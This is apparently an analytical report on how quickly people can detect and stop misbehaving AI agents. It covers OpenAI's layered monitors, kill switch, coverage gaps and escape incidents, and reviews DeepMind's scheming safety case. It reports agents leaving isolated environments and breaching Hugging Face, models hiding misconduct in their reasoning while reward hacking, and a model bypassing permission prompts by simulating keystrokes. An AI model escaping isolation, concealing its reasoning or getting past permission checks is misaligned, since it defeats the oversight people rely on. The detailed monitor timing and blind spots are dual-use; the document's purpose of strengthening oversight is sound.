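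*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports that 30 people in a driving simulator took 3.12 seconds on average to react. The distance to the car ahead and how hard it braked did not significantly affect reaction time, but both affected how long drivers then needed to regain control. A safety case based only on reaction times would have left out this effect of a more dangerous situation.

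Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and control the speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still catching up with the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou tracked the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 78.5% of cases, it fell lower in the 5 seconds after the system disengaged than in the 5 seconds before.

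This doesn't necessarily mean the drivers reacted badly. If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second, the time to collision is 4 seconds. It keeps falling until the car slows, relative to the one ahead, at more than 5² ÷ 20 = 1.25 m/s². A driver who has just touched the brake may not be slowing that quickly yet.

Wang and Zhou considered a conflict resolved when the time to collision had returned to its earlier level, or the gap had stopped closing, for at least a second. The median time to resolution was 2.1 seconds after the system disengaged, but about a quarter of the conflicts lasted more than 5 seconds. These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and most had begun to brake or steer before the system disengaged. The data also exclude anyone who should have taken over and didn't.

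Designers need to allow much more than the takeover time. Liang and colleagues averaged the times that researchers have recommended for takeovers and got 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A short response time can be a sign that the driver had to rush. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds of warning but most safely with 7, and another in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds.

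### What carries over from the simulator

Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined took place in simulators, and only five used real cars. People may react more slowly in a simulator than on the road because they feel less urgency when nobody can get hurt, or faster because they know they are in an experiment. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers involving four car manufacturers, and note that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the direction of an effect may carry over to real roads even if the number of seconds doesn't. For example, it is reasonable to expect that holding a phone slows a driver on a real road, but the delay may not be exactly 1.33 seconds.

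The findings of the takeover experiments apply even less to a person supervising an AI agent, who may have to read a long record of what the agent did before deciding whether anything is wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes handover, when a person takes over because the system has failed or reached its limits, from error detection, when the person has to recognise that the system is behaving inadequately. The takeover experiments mostly measure handover. A reviewer who gets no alert also has to detect the problem, so both the detection delay and the response delay depend on a person.

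### Vigilance and automation bias

A timed response doesn't show whether a person will still be paying attention after a long uneventful period. The safety driver in the Tempe crash, for example, was not paying attention. A timed response also doesn't show automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make both problems worse. Users have to approve one action after another, and after a while they stop paying close attention. The agents also produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts when they supervised coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct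 if it passed its tests.

They also think supervision gets harder over time. A person who leaves the work to an agent gets less practice and loses the skills needed to notice a mistake. This extends an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. The same concern applies to a reviewer who sees the system's answer first, because people are more likely to agree with an answer if they haven't yet formed their own.

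*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that reviews other people's research and reports no experiments of its own. It therefore supports the claim that reviewers can become inattentive but doesn't provide a miss rate for a safety case. Some of its evidence comes from developers' own accounts of their work, which may not be typical.

A developer therefore has to measure its own reviewers, and accuracy and response time can be misleading. Suppose one alert in 200 is a real problem. A reviewer who dismisses every alert after two seconds is fast and right 99.5% of the time, but prevents nothing. The developer could detect this by mixing known problems into the reviewer's normal work and counting the misses. These tests also make problems less rare, which may keep the reviewer more alert. The developer should keep running them, since the miss rate may rise if they stop.

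### How workload lengthens the delay

An attentive reviewer can still be late because other alerts are waiting. Suppose a reviewer takes 5 minutes on average to clear an alert, or 12 an hour. If alerts arrive at random, handling times vary randomly (both exponentially distributed) and the reviewer takes alerts in order, the mean time from an alert's arrival to its clearance is

60 ÷ (12 − arrivals per hour) minutes.

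| Alerts per hour | Mean time to clear | Cleared within 15 minutes | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 78% | 30 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 39% | 90 minutes |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 22% | 180 minutes |

At 10 alerts an hour, the reviewer is free for a sixth of the time, but when several alerts arrive close together, a queue forms and takes a long time to clear. Alerts take 30 minutes on average, including the wait, and 37% take longer than that. One more alert an hour doubles the mean to 60 minutes.

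These figures are hypothetical. Real alerts often come in bursts, like the alarm floods in process plants, and these bursts would make the delays longer. A team can shorten the delay for the most serious alerts by handling them first, as long as it can recognise them before reading them.

The example shows why developers have to design monitoring and review together. Suppose a developer makes its monitor more sensitive, so that it raises each alarm 10 minutes sooner but produces one more false alarm an hour. If the reviewer was already getting 10 alarms an hour, the detection delay falls by 10 minutes but the mean response delay rises by 30, so the total delay grows by 20 minutes.

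If a second reviewer shared the queue of 10 alerts an hour, each reviewer's workload would halve, but the mean time to clear an alert would fall much further, from 30 minutes to about 6. With only one reviewer, removing five false alarms an hour would reduce it to less than 9 minutes. Asking the reviewer to work faster would also shorten the calculated queue, but it could encourage the careless approvals that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

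### Which percentile should a safety case use?

The right percentile of the time required depends on how much the safety case credits human oversight. Suppose it credits a person with reducing the risk tenfold, which allows a failure probability of 0.1. If the person makes a mistake 5% of the time even with enough time to respond, at most about 5% of responses can be late, because 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 is just under 0.1. The 95th percentile of the time required must therefore fit within the time available. If the monitor's missed detections also count towards the 0.1, even fewer responses can be late.

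To claim a hundredfold reduction, a developer would need to use something like the 99.5th percentile of response times. That reduction would match the failure rate of 0.01 that the NRC assumed for trained operators early in an accident. The 99.5th percentile is much harder to demonstrate than the 95th. Showing with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of responses are late takes 59 representative responses with none late, and showing the same for 0.5% takes 598. The 95th percentile is therefore a reasonable minimum for the usual tenfold credit, and a developer with only a few dozen timed responses shouldn't claim more.

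The percentile should apply to the whole time required, including the detection delay. Confusing cases may be slow to both detect and diagnose, so timing both steps on the same events is better than combining figures from separate tests.

A safety case has to count people who never respond as late. In the rough estimate for drivers, the 95th percentile was 5.3 seconds. If 3% of drivers never responded, the time by which 95% of all drivers had acted would rise to about 6.5 seconds. If more than 5% never responded, no amount of time would be enough for 95% to act, and the safety case would need another safeguard.

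Drills that staff know about in advance can make all of these figures look too good. In the takeover studies, drivers were about half a second faster when they could anticipate the takeover. They were also a second faster the second time than the first, which is more than a third of the mean takeover time. Most of the studies tested the same people under more than one condition, so the published averages may be too low for someone taking over for the first time.

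Warning staff about a drill removes the surprise, and it also shortens their response in other ways. Staff who expect a drill are awake and at their desks, they are less likely to wonder whether the alert is real, and they may have cleared their other work. In the example with 10 alerts an hour, a reviewer who empties the queue before a drill will clear the test alert in 5 minutes on average, whereas a real one would take 30. Doubling the drill time, as the NRC's expert panel suggested for fires, would still give an estimate of only 10 minutes. Drills should therefore be unannounced, at random hours and under the normal workload, and each person's first attempt should count.

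## What response times do AI developers claim for monitoring and shutdown?

OpenAI has published time limits or targets for several of the steps between a warning sign in an AI agent's behaviour and the agent stopping, which add up to about an hour. When one of its agents got out of a restricted training environment in September 2026, an alert came after about 12 minutes, but the training run continued for another two and a half hours.

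Most of these figures date from after July 2026, when agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### The August rules

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags a concern, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

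The second limit makes the decision easier because staff must pause the agent if an alert is still unresolved after 30 minutes. They don't have to prove that the agent is dangerous or choose between several responses. ONR accepts quick responses from crane drivers for a similar reason. Slow reviews then lead to lost research time, as long as staff do pause the agent on time. Suppose the time staff take to clear a false alert is lognormally distributed, with a median of 15 minutes and a 95th percentile of 60 minutes. About one false alert in five would then lead to a needless pause.

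The August rule still depends on someone answering the page and pausing the agent, whereas a car that follows Regulation 157 stops by itself if the driver does nothing. If the person paged is asleep, the half hour can run out while the agent keeps working.

The August rules cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results.) On 7 August, OpenAI decided that a newer model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. Before these changes, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on its most advanced training runs and on employees' use of its models, leaving some tool use unmonitored.

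OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, though this varies a lot between jobs. That is enough to give the company a reason to check some activity less often or less thoroughly.

### How a concern becomes an alert

The first half hour starts when the monitors flag a concern, so it excludes any time an agent misbehaves before then. That delay depends on the design of the monitoring system, which OpenAI described on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The table follows the account by NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet.

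| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes, which are small, cheap classifiers | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1 | An AI reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An AI investigator | The agent's earlier work and the purpose of the task |
| 3 | A further automated investigation, for sensitive work | Network logs, system data and past incidents |

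People come in only after these layers, which saves staff a great deal of work. Suppose agents produce 100,000 stretches of activity a day and the reviewer in Layer 1 wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, or about 2,000. If a person spent 10 minutes on each, the false flags would take more than 330 hours a day. If the investigator in Layer 2 dismisses 98% of them, about 40 remain, which take less than 7 hours. But the investigation takes time, so the real alerts reach staff later.

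Extra layers also create more chances to miss a real problem, because it goes unreported if any one layer dismisses it. In a chemical plant, by contrast, an accident happens only if every protection layer fails. If Layers 1 to 3 each miss 5% of the real problems that reach them, together they miss about 14%. This exceeds the 10% allowed for a tenfold risk reduction, even if every person responds instantly.

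As a partial check on what the Layer 0 probes miss, OpenAI sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. This sample has only a 5% chance of including any one stretch of misbehavior that the probes miss, and about a 64% chance of including at least one of 20 such stretches. It is therefore more useful for estimating the probes' miss rate than for stopping a particular agent. Activity from advanced reinforcement learning runs and from employees' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

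For these two kinds of work, the reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more. Neither event happens at fixed intervals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models whose actions may unfold over hours, days or even weeks. An agent waiting for a long computation may produce too little text to need a summary, so the time between checks could be long. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit this part of the delay.

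NDTV Profit also reports that, after the investigation, high-priority security alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert if paging is switched on. This typical time doesn't cover the slow cases, which matter most for a safety case.

The agent keeps working while all this happens, because the monitoring is asynchronous. Holding each action until a monitor has approved it would prevent this, but could slow the agent down a lot. If each check took 10 seconds, an agent that took 1,000 actions would spend almost 3 hours waiting.

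OpenAI leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example, partly because a model penalised for revealing misconduct in its reasoning could learn to hide it. The company says it has seen agents do this while they continued to exploit flaws in how it awards rewards. The stated times apply only to behaviour that the monitors can recognise, so detection could take much longer if a model learned to conceal what it was doing, even if the stated limits stayed the same.

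### Control Room

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service to track its research jobs and stop them. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), each job registers with Control Room and gets an identifier, which it attaches to every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks that the job still has permission before answering each request. After a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, the engine refuses the job's requests and the model produces nothing more for it.

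According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as calling this the maximum time after Control Room receives the instruction. The 35 seconds therefore don't include any delay between deciding to stop a job and sending the instruction.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that the central service can handle the number of requests. An engine can keep using a stored permission for a short time after the stop order. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

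Control Room is fail-closed, so if the engines can't get permission because the service has broken down or someone has tampered with it, they refuse all requests until it works again. A breakdown therefore stops the research, unlike in the chemical plant example, where the breakdown of the control system silenced the alarm. CIOL, an Indian technology outlet, reports that this arrangement already applied to research with OpenAI's most advanced models at the time of the announcement, and that the company expected to extend it to the rest within days.

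OpenAI put the stop in the inference engines because researchers write and frequently change the code for their own jobs, and a mistake in that code might prevent a job from stopping itself. There are relatively few inference engines, so it is easier to build a reliable check into them. The stop would not work on an engine without the check, and OpenAI continuously scans for unauthorised engines.

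Blocking a model's output doesn't undo what the agent has already done. CIOL notes that the job's own code can keep running after the stop. For example, if the agent has started a program that copies files, the program may continue without further output from the model. Control Room would need other controls, such as cutting the network connection, to stop it. The response time in a safety case should run until the last harmful process ends, which could be well after the 35 seconds.

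### The role of safety cases

Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case before starting any research job in which a model acts as an agent. Each job is linked to its safety case when it registers with Control Room.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The company relies most on restricted environments and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave. As the model gets wider access, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built into the surrounding system.

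The requirement makes it harder to run an agent without first arguing that it is safe. How much this helps depends on the argument's claims about timing. A one-hour response may be quick enough for an agent that can only edit files in an isolated environment, but much too slow for one that can send messages to strangers. A safety case that credits human reviewers should therefore include how much time they have to respond, given the agent's particular job, and evidence that they can respond within it.

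It should also say what happens if an assumption turns out to be wrong. Suppose 50 jobs have safety cases that assume the same isolated environment, and one agent finds a way out. Stopping that job leaves 49 others relying on an assumption known to be false. The company should pause all 50 until it has fixed the flaw, so the people who answer the alert need the authority to do that.

### Adding up the delays

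The table combines the August limits with Control Room's maximum. The last column adds a 30-minute wait for the next check, the longest wait OpenAI is aiming for.

| Step | Stated time | Total from the surfaced concern | Total if a check comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next check of the agent's work | 30 minutes | – | 30 minutes |
| Alert | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Staff try to show that the alert is false | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
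| Control Room blocks further output | 35 seconds | about 61 minutes | about 91 minutes |

OpenAI doesn't publish either total, and the steps may overlap. For example, the 15 minutes that a page typically takes may fall within the first half hour. The total from a surfaced concern falls to about 46 minutes if those 15 minutes replace the half hour, and rises to about 76 if they are added to it. OpenAI could settle this by publishing one figure for the whole sequence, from the agent's first unauthorised action to its last.

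The figures also differ in how firm they are. Thirty-five seconds is a stated maximum, the time to an alert is an aim, the pause time is what OpenAI expects of its staff, and the 30 minutes between checks is a goal it hasn't yet reached. Their total of 91 minutes is therefore a rough estimate of the intended response time, and an actual response could take longer.

A check can also miss a problem that a later check catches. If each check catches a continuing problem four times out of five, one problem in five has to wait for at least one more check, and its total would be about 121 minutes.

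Investigation and decisions take up nearly all of the stated 61 minutes. Control Room's 35 seconds are about 1% of the total, so eliminating them would make almost no difference. Pausing the agent automatically when the alert goes out would save 30 minutes, because the agent could do nothing while staff investigated. NDTV Profit reports that some critical alerts already trigger an automatic pause.

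OpenAI used the same order for the long-running model it described in July. A monitor that flags a session can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. A slow response from the user then delays the work instead of giving the agent more time to do harm, but every false alarm interrupts useful work. OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately conservative and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It says the adjustment did not weaken the protection, but it gives no false alarm rate from before or after the change.

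### The September incident

In September 2026, an agent in a training run contacted a chatbot on the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. CIOL gives the most complete timeline. The last row adds the two and a half hours to the 12 minutes before the alert.

| Event | Minutes since the agent's request |
|---|---|
| Agent contacts the outside chatbot | 0 |
| Monitoring system raises an alert | about 12 |
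| A person acknowledges the alert | about 15 |
| Staff stop the training run by hand | about 162 |

The alert and the acknowledgement were quick, but about 93% of the total time passed between the alert and the stop. If the alert counted as critical, the stop was two hours late, because the August rules called for a pause by about minute 42.

According to NDTV, OpenAI explained that the run hadn't stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". An automatic stop can therefore make a human responder less likely to act, because someone who expects the system to stop a dangerous run may assume that nothing is badly wrong while it is still running. A safety case that counted the automatic stop and the responder as independent safeguards would have overstated the protection they provided.

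The incident also shows the danger of timing only part of a response. Business Today reports that the alert came within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it 3 minutes later, which let the team investigate while the run was still going. Detection succeeded, but a drill that ended when someone acknowledged the alert would have recorded about 15 minutes and missed the two and a half hours that followed. Studies of drivers have the same weakness if they stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel.

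If the responder had used Control Room to order a stop on acknowledging the alert, the model's output would have ended before minute 16. But a faster stop mechanism doesn't help a confused team decide whether to stop. The published timeline doesn't show how much of the two and a half hours was spent deciding and how much shutting the run down, so we can't tell how much time Control Room would have saved. CIOL points out that OpenAI hasn't established that Control Room alone would have prevented the earlier incidents.

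OpenAI could find out by running unannounced test alerts that end only when the model has stopped producing output. Some tests should include a failure of the automatic stop, since that situation confused its staff. The company should also make clear to responders that they must decide what to do about a run that continues after a critical alert.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. It now says the responsible approach is to train such models without live internet access. This is a form of throttling because it limits an agent's reach. If the isolation holds, an agent can do much less damage during an hour's delay, and the safety case depends less on how quickly people respond.

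### The July incident and the replay

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, an article in a Spanish-language technology publication, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the company doesn't intend) weren't running in the tests where the July incident began. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

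OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitors switched on. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

On those figures, even a slow response would have prevented the breach. If staff had taken the full half hour to decide and Control Room had then stopped the agents, more than 29 hours would have remained before the breach. A delay of two and a half hours, as in September, would still have left more than 27 hours. The replay therefore supports a claim that monitoring would have helped in July, but it does not show that OpenAI's staff respond quickly.

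The margin is so large partly because it is measured from the alert to the breach. If the harmful event is the agents' departure from the test environment, the margin is negative, because the alert came half an hour later. The margin is also negative in the September case, where the agent contacted the chatbot before the alert. Monitoring that works after the fact can stop an escape from leading to something worse, but only isolation can prevent the escape.

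The replay is weaker evidence than a live test. OpenAI ran the replay itself and, according to Diario TI, has published no independent validation. The company also knew what had happened, so it could have designed or adjusted the monitors to recognise that pattern. An incident that looked different might take longer to detect or go unnoticed. And because the replay used recorded behaviour, it couldn't show how agents would act if they knew the new monitors were watching them.

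It also tested only the monitors, so nobody had to wake up, read the evidence, and decide whether to interrupt an important test. There is some evidence from September about the human part of the response, and it is much less encouraging.

An earlier replay at OpenAI had similar limits. After pausing employees' access to the long-running model, the company re-created a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. Its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the company gave no detection times. It also warned that the model wouldn't always repeat the same actions, partly because the situations couldn't be re-created perfectly.

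### Coverage and independent checks

The main difference between the July incident and its replay is that the monitors were on only in the replay. A developer can have excellent response times wherever it monitors its agents and still miss a serious incident elsewhere. P(detection) should therefore account for monitoring coverage as well as the accuracy of the monitors.

OpenAI has greatly expanded its monitoring. Diario TI reports that it now monitors all reinforcement learning runs, evaluations and tool use for models at least as capable as Astra, and all of its employees' Codex traffic. For somewhat less capable models, it monitors most work. "Most" is hard to use in a safety case. If it meant 95%, the unmonitored 5% would account for half of the failures that a tenfold risk reduction allows. If it meant 90%, the unmonitored 10% would account for all of them, so the monitors and staff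 would have to be perfect on the rest.

Control Room's fail-closed stop can block a job that has no permission, but a job with permission but no working monitor would continue unless losing the monitor also triggered a stop. In July, the tests ran without the monitors. A safety case should cover what happens to an agent when its monitor breaks down or someone forgets to switch it on.

OpenAI's figures apply to its own staff and research. It has an adapted version of the monitoring for some customers who use its most capable models, but this version doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Where the system supports it, the monitor can pause the conversation and show the user what it found. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams, so the person who responds works for the customer. A company that runs an agent overnight with nobody on call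 might take eight hours to respond, so its safety case can't rely on OpenAI's half-hour figure.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outsiders examined part of the system for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring as it stood before the August changes.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. These tests are a better basis for a safety case than the two incidents alone, provided they include harmless activity as well as attacks, because a monitor that flagged everything would detect every attack.

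CIOL reports that OpenAI has released no independent measurements of Control Room's speed under different conditions. OpenAI also has not said how often it has used the system to stop jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms. The 35-second figure is plausible because it comes from a known feature of the design and engineers can easily test it many times. Outsiders have less reason to rely on the two half-hour limits, which depend on people and on how many other alerts those people must handle.

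### Halting a model and stopping an agent

A developer's official framework may include little detail on how fast its staff respond, even if the company has set limits elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations, has a section on incident response that lists the steps staff take but gives no time for any of them. OpenAI may learn of a safety incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then assess its severity, notify the right teams, investigate, and contain it if necessary. The section mentions deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities, but meeting them does not ensure that staff stop the agent in time.

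Developers' safety policies have also long included commitments to stop, though these usually apply to a model's development or deployment as a whole. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It found that the policies committed developers to halting development and deployment if their safeguards weren't good enough to manage the risks. The policies also set out when to evaluate a model, typically during training and both before and after deployment.

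Such a commitment concerns whether to keep developing or offering a model. Managers can spend weeks on that decision and still keep their promise, especially if the model isn't yet in use. A reviewer stopping a running agent may have less than an hour. In a safety case, neither the company's willingness to halt a project nor how often it evaluates its models is evidence of how fast the reviewer can act.

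Comparing Anthropic or Google DeepMind with OpenAI would require the same figures from each: the share of agent activity it monitors, the longest time between checks, the time from a flag to an alert, and the time from the alert until the agent can no longer act. Each developer would also have to say whether a figure is a target, a typical value or a measured maximum. A developer that publishes fewer times doesn't necessarily have weaker oversight, because one that checks every action before it happens might not need a half-hour limit.

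## Can the time before an AI agent causes harm be known in advance?

Nobody can give a single figure for how long an AI agent takes to cause harm, because an agent can choose among many actions and some take effect within seconds. A developer can sometimes calculate a minimum time for one kind of harm, such as copying a very large file out of the company. For actions that could do harm immediately, the developer can require a person's approval before the agent proceeds.

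Engineers can calculate when a heated vessel will burst because it heats at a known rate and can fail in only a limited number of ways. An agent that writes code and runs commands has far more ways to do harm. It could delete a database with one command, email a confidential file to a stranger in under a minute, or weaken a security check through small changes over several months. A single estimate of the time before harm would have to cover the fastest of these, so it would be a few seconds, too short for any human to respond.

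Running many copies shortens the time further. Suppose a faulty trading agent places one wrong order a second, and 10,000 wrong orders would cause serious damage. A person has almost 3 hours to stop it. If the company runs 100 copies with the same fault, together they reach that total in 100 seconds.

### A requirement for faster oversight

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, tried to write safety requirements for agents without knowing the time available. They analysed an imaginary AI company whose staff use an agent to write code, basing it on what real developers have published. They decided against fault trees, which trace an accident back to the parts that failed, partly because a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable trigger. They also decided against multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps,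 a method similar to one used in process plants. Nobody has an accepted way to divide a loss of control into steps, and no such catastrophe has happened from which to estimate the rates.

Their main method for finding hazards was Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the system states that could lead to them, called hazards, then maps who controls what. For each control action, such as stopping the agent, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if someone omits it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it too early or too late, or ends it at the wrong moment. Finally, the analyst works out why that might happen.

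In one of the unsafe actions identified, the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have recognised the problem but had to wait for slow approval, or the alert may have been stuck in a queue. Automated systems may also have picked up the harmful output before the stop took effect. All of this can happen without any equipment breaking down.

The hazard that matters most for timing is that the agent works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene. Carlucci and colleagues derive three requirements from it:

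- Detection and intervention must be faster than the agent for any safety-relevant action.
- If they are not, the system must detect the gap and slow the agent down, or hold back its outputs, until oversight catches up.
- If the agent has already caused losses, the company must stop it, check everything it did while oversight was too slow, repair the harm, and change the design before restarting it.

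### Can anyone test the requirement?

The first requirement is that the delay "must be shorter than the AI system's operational velocity for any safety-relevant action". This can't be tested as written because it compares a length of time with a rate.

There are two ways to repair it. One is to require the delay to be shorter than the time the agent takes to perform an action. An agent that acts every 10 seconds takes 180 actions in half an hour, so any such agent would fail if its monitoring took that long. The other is to require the delay to be shorter than the time from the action to the harm. The same timing condition applies to reactors and chemical plants, but nobody knows how long that time is for an AI agent.

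The second requirement has a similar gap, because the developer must know how much to slow the agent down. Suppose oversight takes 90 minutes and the quickest route to a particular harm takes 60 actions. The agent must then take more than 90 seconds over each action. If a single action can cause the harm, slowing the agent down won't help unless it waits for approval.

A company can at least measure its own delay. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that it give auditors the time from alert to intervention and the share of activity it monitors. The public would see only summaries, because the details could help an attacker. The measured delay also depends on when the clock starts. The half-hour delay in their imaginary company comes from OpenAI's description of its monitoring in March 2026, before the August rules, and it runs from the end of an interaction. If an agent does something harmful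 in the first hour of an eight-hour run that counts as one interaction, the half hour starts at least seven hours after the action.

It is much harder to test how quickly the agent could do harm. Even if testers find many routes to harm that all take longer than the claimed minimum time, they may have missed a faster one that would disprove the claim. The minimum time can also change suddenly if the company replaces the model, and its monitors may still be calibrated to the old one.

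Carlucci and colleagues had no data from inside a developer, so they couldn't confirm that the hazards they describe occur in practice. They also point out that other analysts might produce a different list from the same documents. Their study is a good source of questions for a safety case, but it can't be used to determine how long an agent would take to cause harm.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

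Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. DeepMind argues that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It reasons that to cause such harm, a model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and how people are using it) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. DeepMind concluded from its tests that the model lacked at least one of these.

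DeepMind supports the claim about stealth by arguing that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's safety case. They came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's (part of the University of London) and SaferAI. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a step in the argument. They also wrote three counter-cases, including one about human oversight. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case hasn't established its conclusion.

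Their most important objection for timing is that DeepMind doesn't specify the oversight its safety case relies on. It leaves out who reviews the model's work, who can approve its actions, how long an intervention takes, and how staff would escalate a concern or shut the model down. Without these details, nobody can estimate the time required or compare it with the time available.

The reviewers also doubt that people can oversee an AI system as well as they oversee employees. An AI system can work too fast and produce too much for anyone to check, and a company has an economic incentive to relax its controls. The system may also influence the people overseeing it. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

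Barrett and colleagues cite two software accidents to show that ordinary oversight can fail without any stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than 4 million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. That is about 1,500 orders a second and $10 million a minute. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

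These were accidents in ordinary software, so they don't show what a scheming model could do. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for a severe financial loss. But the accidents expose a weakness in the claim about stealth, because an agent only has to avoid detection until the harm is done. An agent that can do the harm in 45 minutes may need little stealth if oversight takes an hour.

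DeepMind had anticipated several of these objections. According to the reviewers, it acknowledges in its safety case that AI systems may act much faster than people, and that companies may trust them more and supervise them less. DeepMind still argues that its case will hold in the near future. The reviewers object that it does not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk is acceptable.

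Leaving response times for later is reasonable in an exploratory paper, but not in a safety case used to decide on deployment. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell which of these DeepMind's safety case was. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests.

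### Making the agent wait

A developer can avoid estimating how long a reviewer has before an action causes harm by holding the action until someone approves it. If the reviewer takes an hour, the agent waits an hour, and if nobody answers, the agent doesn't act. This removes the risk that the reviewer is too late, but the reviewer can still make the wrong decision. A reviewer who approves 30% of harmful actions reduces the risk by a factor of only about 3, however long the agent waits.

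Developers already hold some agent actions until a person has reviewed them. In the arrangements that Carlucci and colleagues reconstruct from public documents, staff normally review an agent's code before it enters the shared codebase and usually have to approve commands that aren't on a permitted list. These holds have to be outside the agent's control. Carlucci and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the company's Claude Mythos Preview model got past permission prompts by simulating keystrokes.

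Holding an action for approval works only if it is safe to do nothing in the meantime. An agent that has to open a cooling valve within 20 minutes can't wait an hour for approval, so the reviewer again has to respond within the time limit.

### Testing supervisors at the last moment

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested how well AI supervisors use the moment before an irreversible action. In the simulated back office of an online shop, AI agents gave refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock. Before each refund, cancellation, email or stock adjustment, and before the agent declared the task finished, a supervisor saw the work so far and the agent's next action. It could let the action proceed or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. It didn't know whether the run would fail.

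To measure the effect of the supervisor's intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the point where the supervisor intervened. They let the agent continue five times after the supervisor's action and five times after its own original action, then compared the success rates. They used 62 runs that had reliably failed and 25 that had reliably succeeded.

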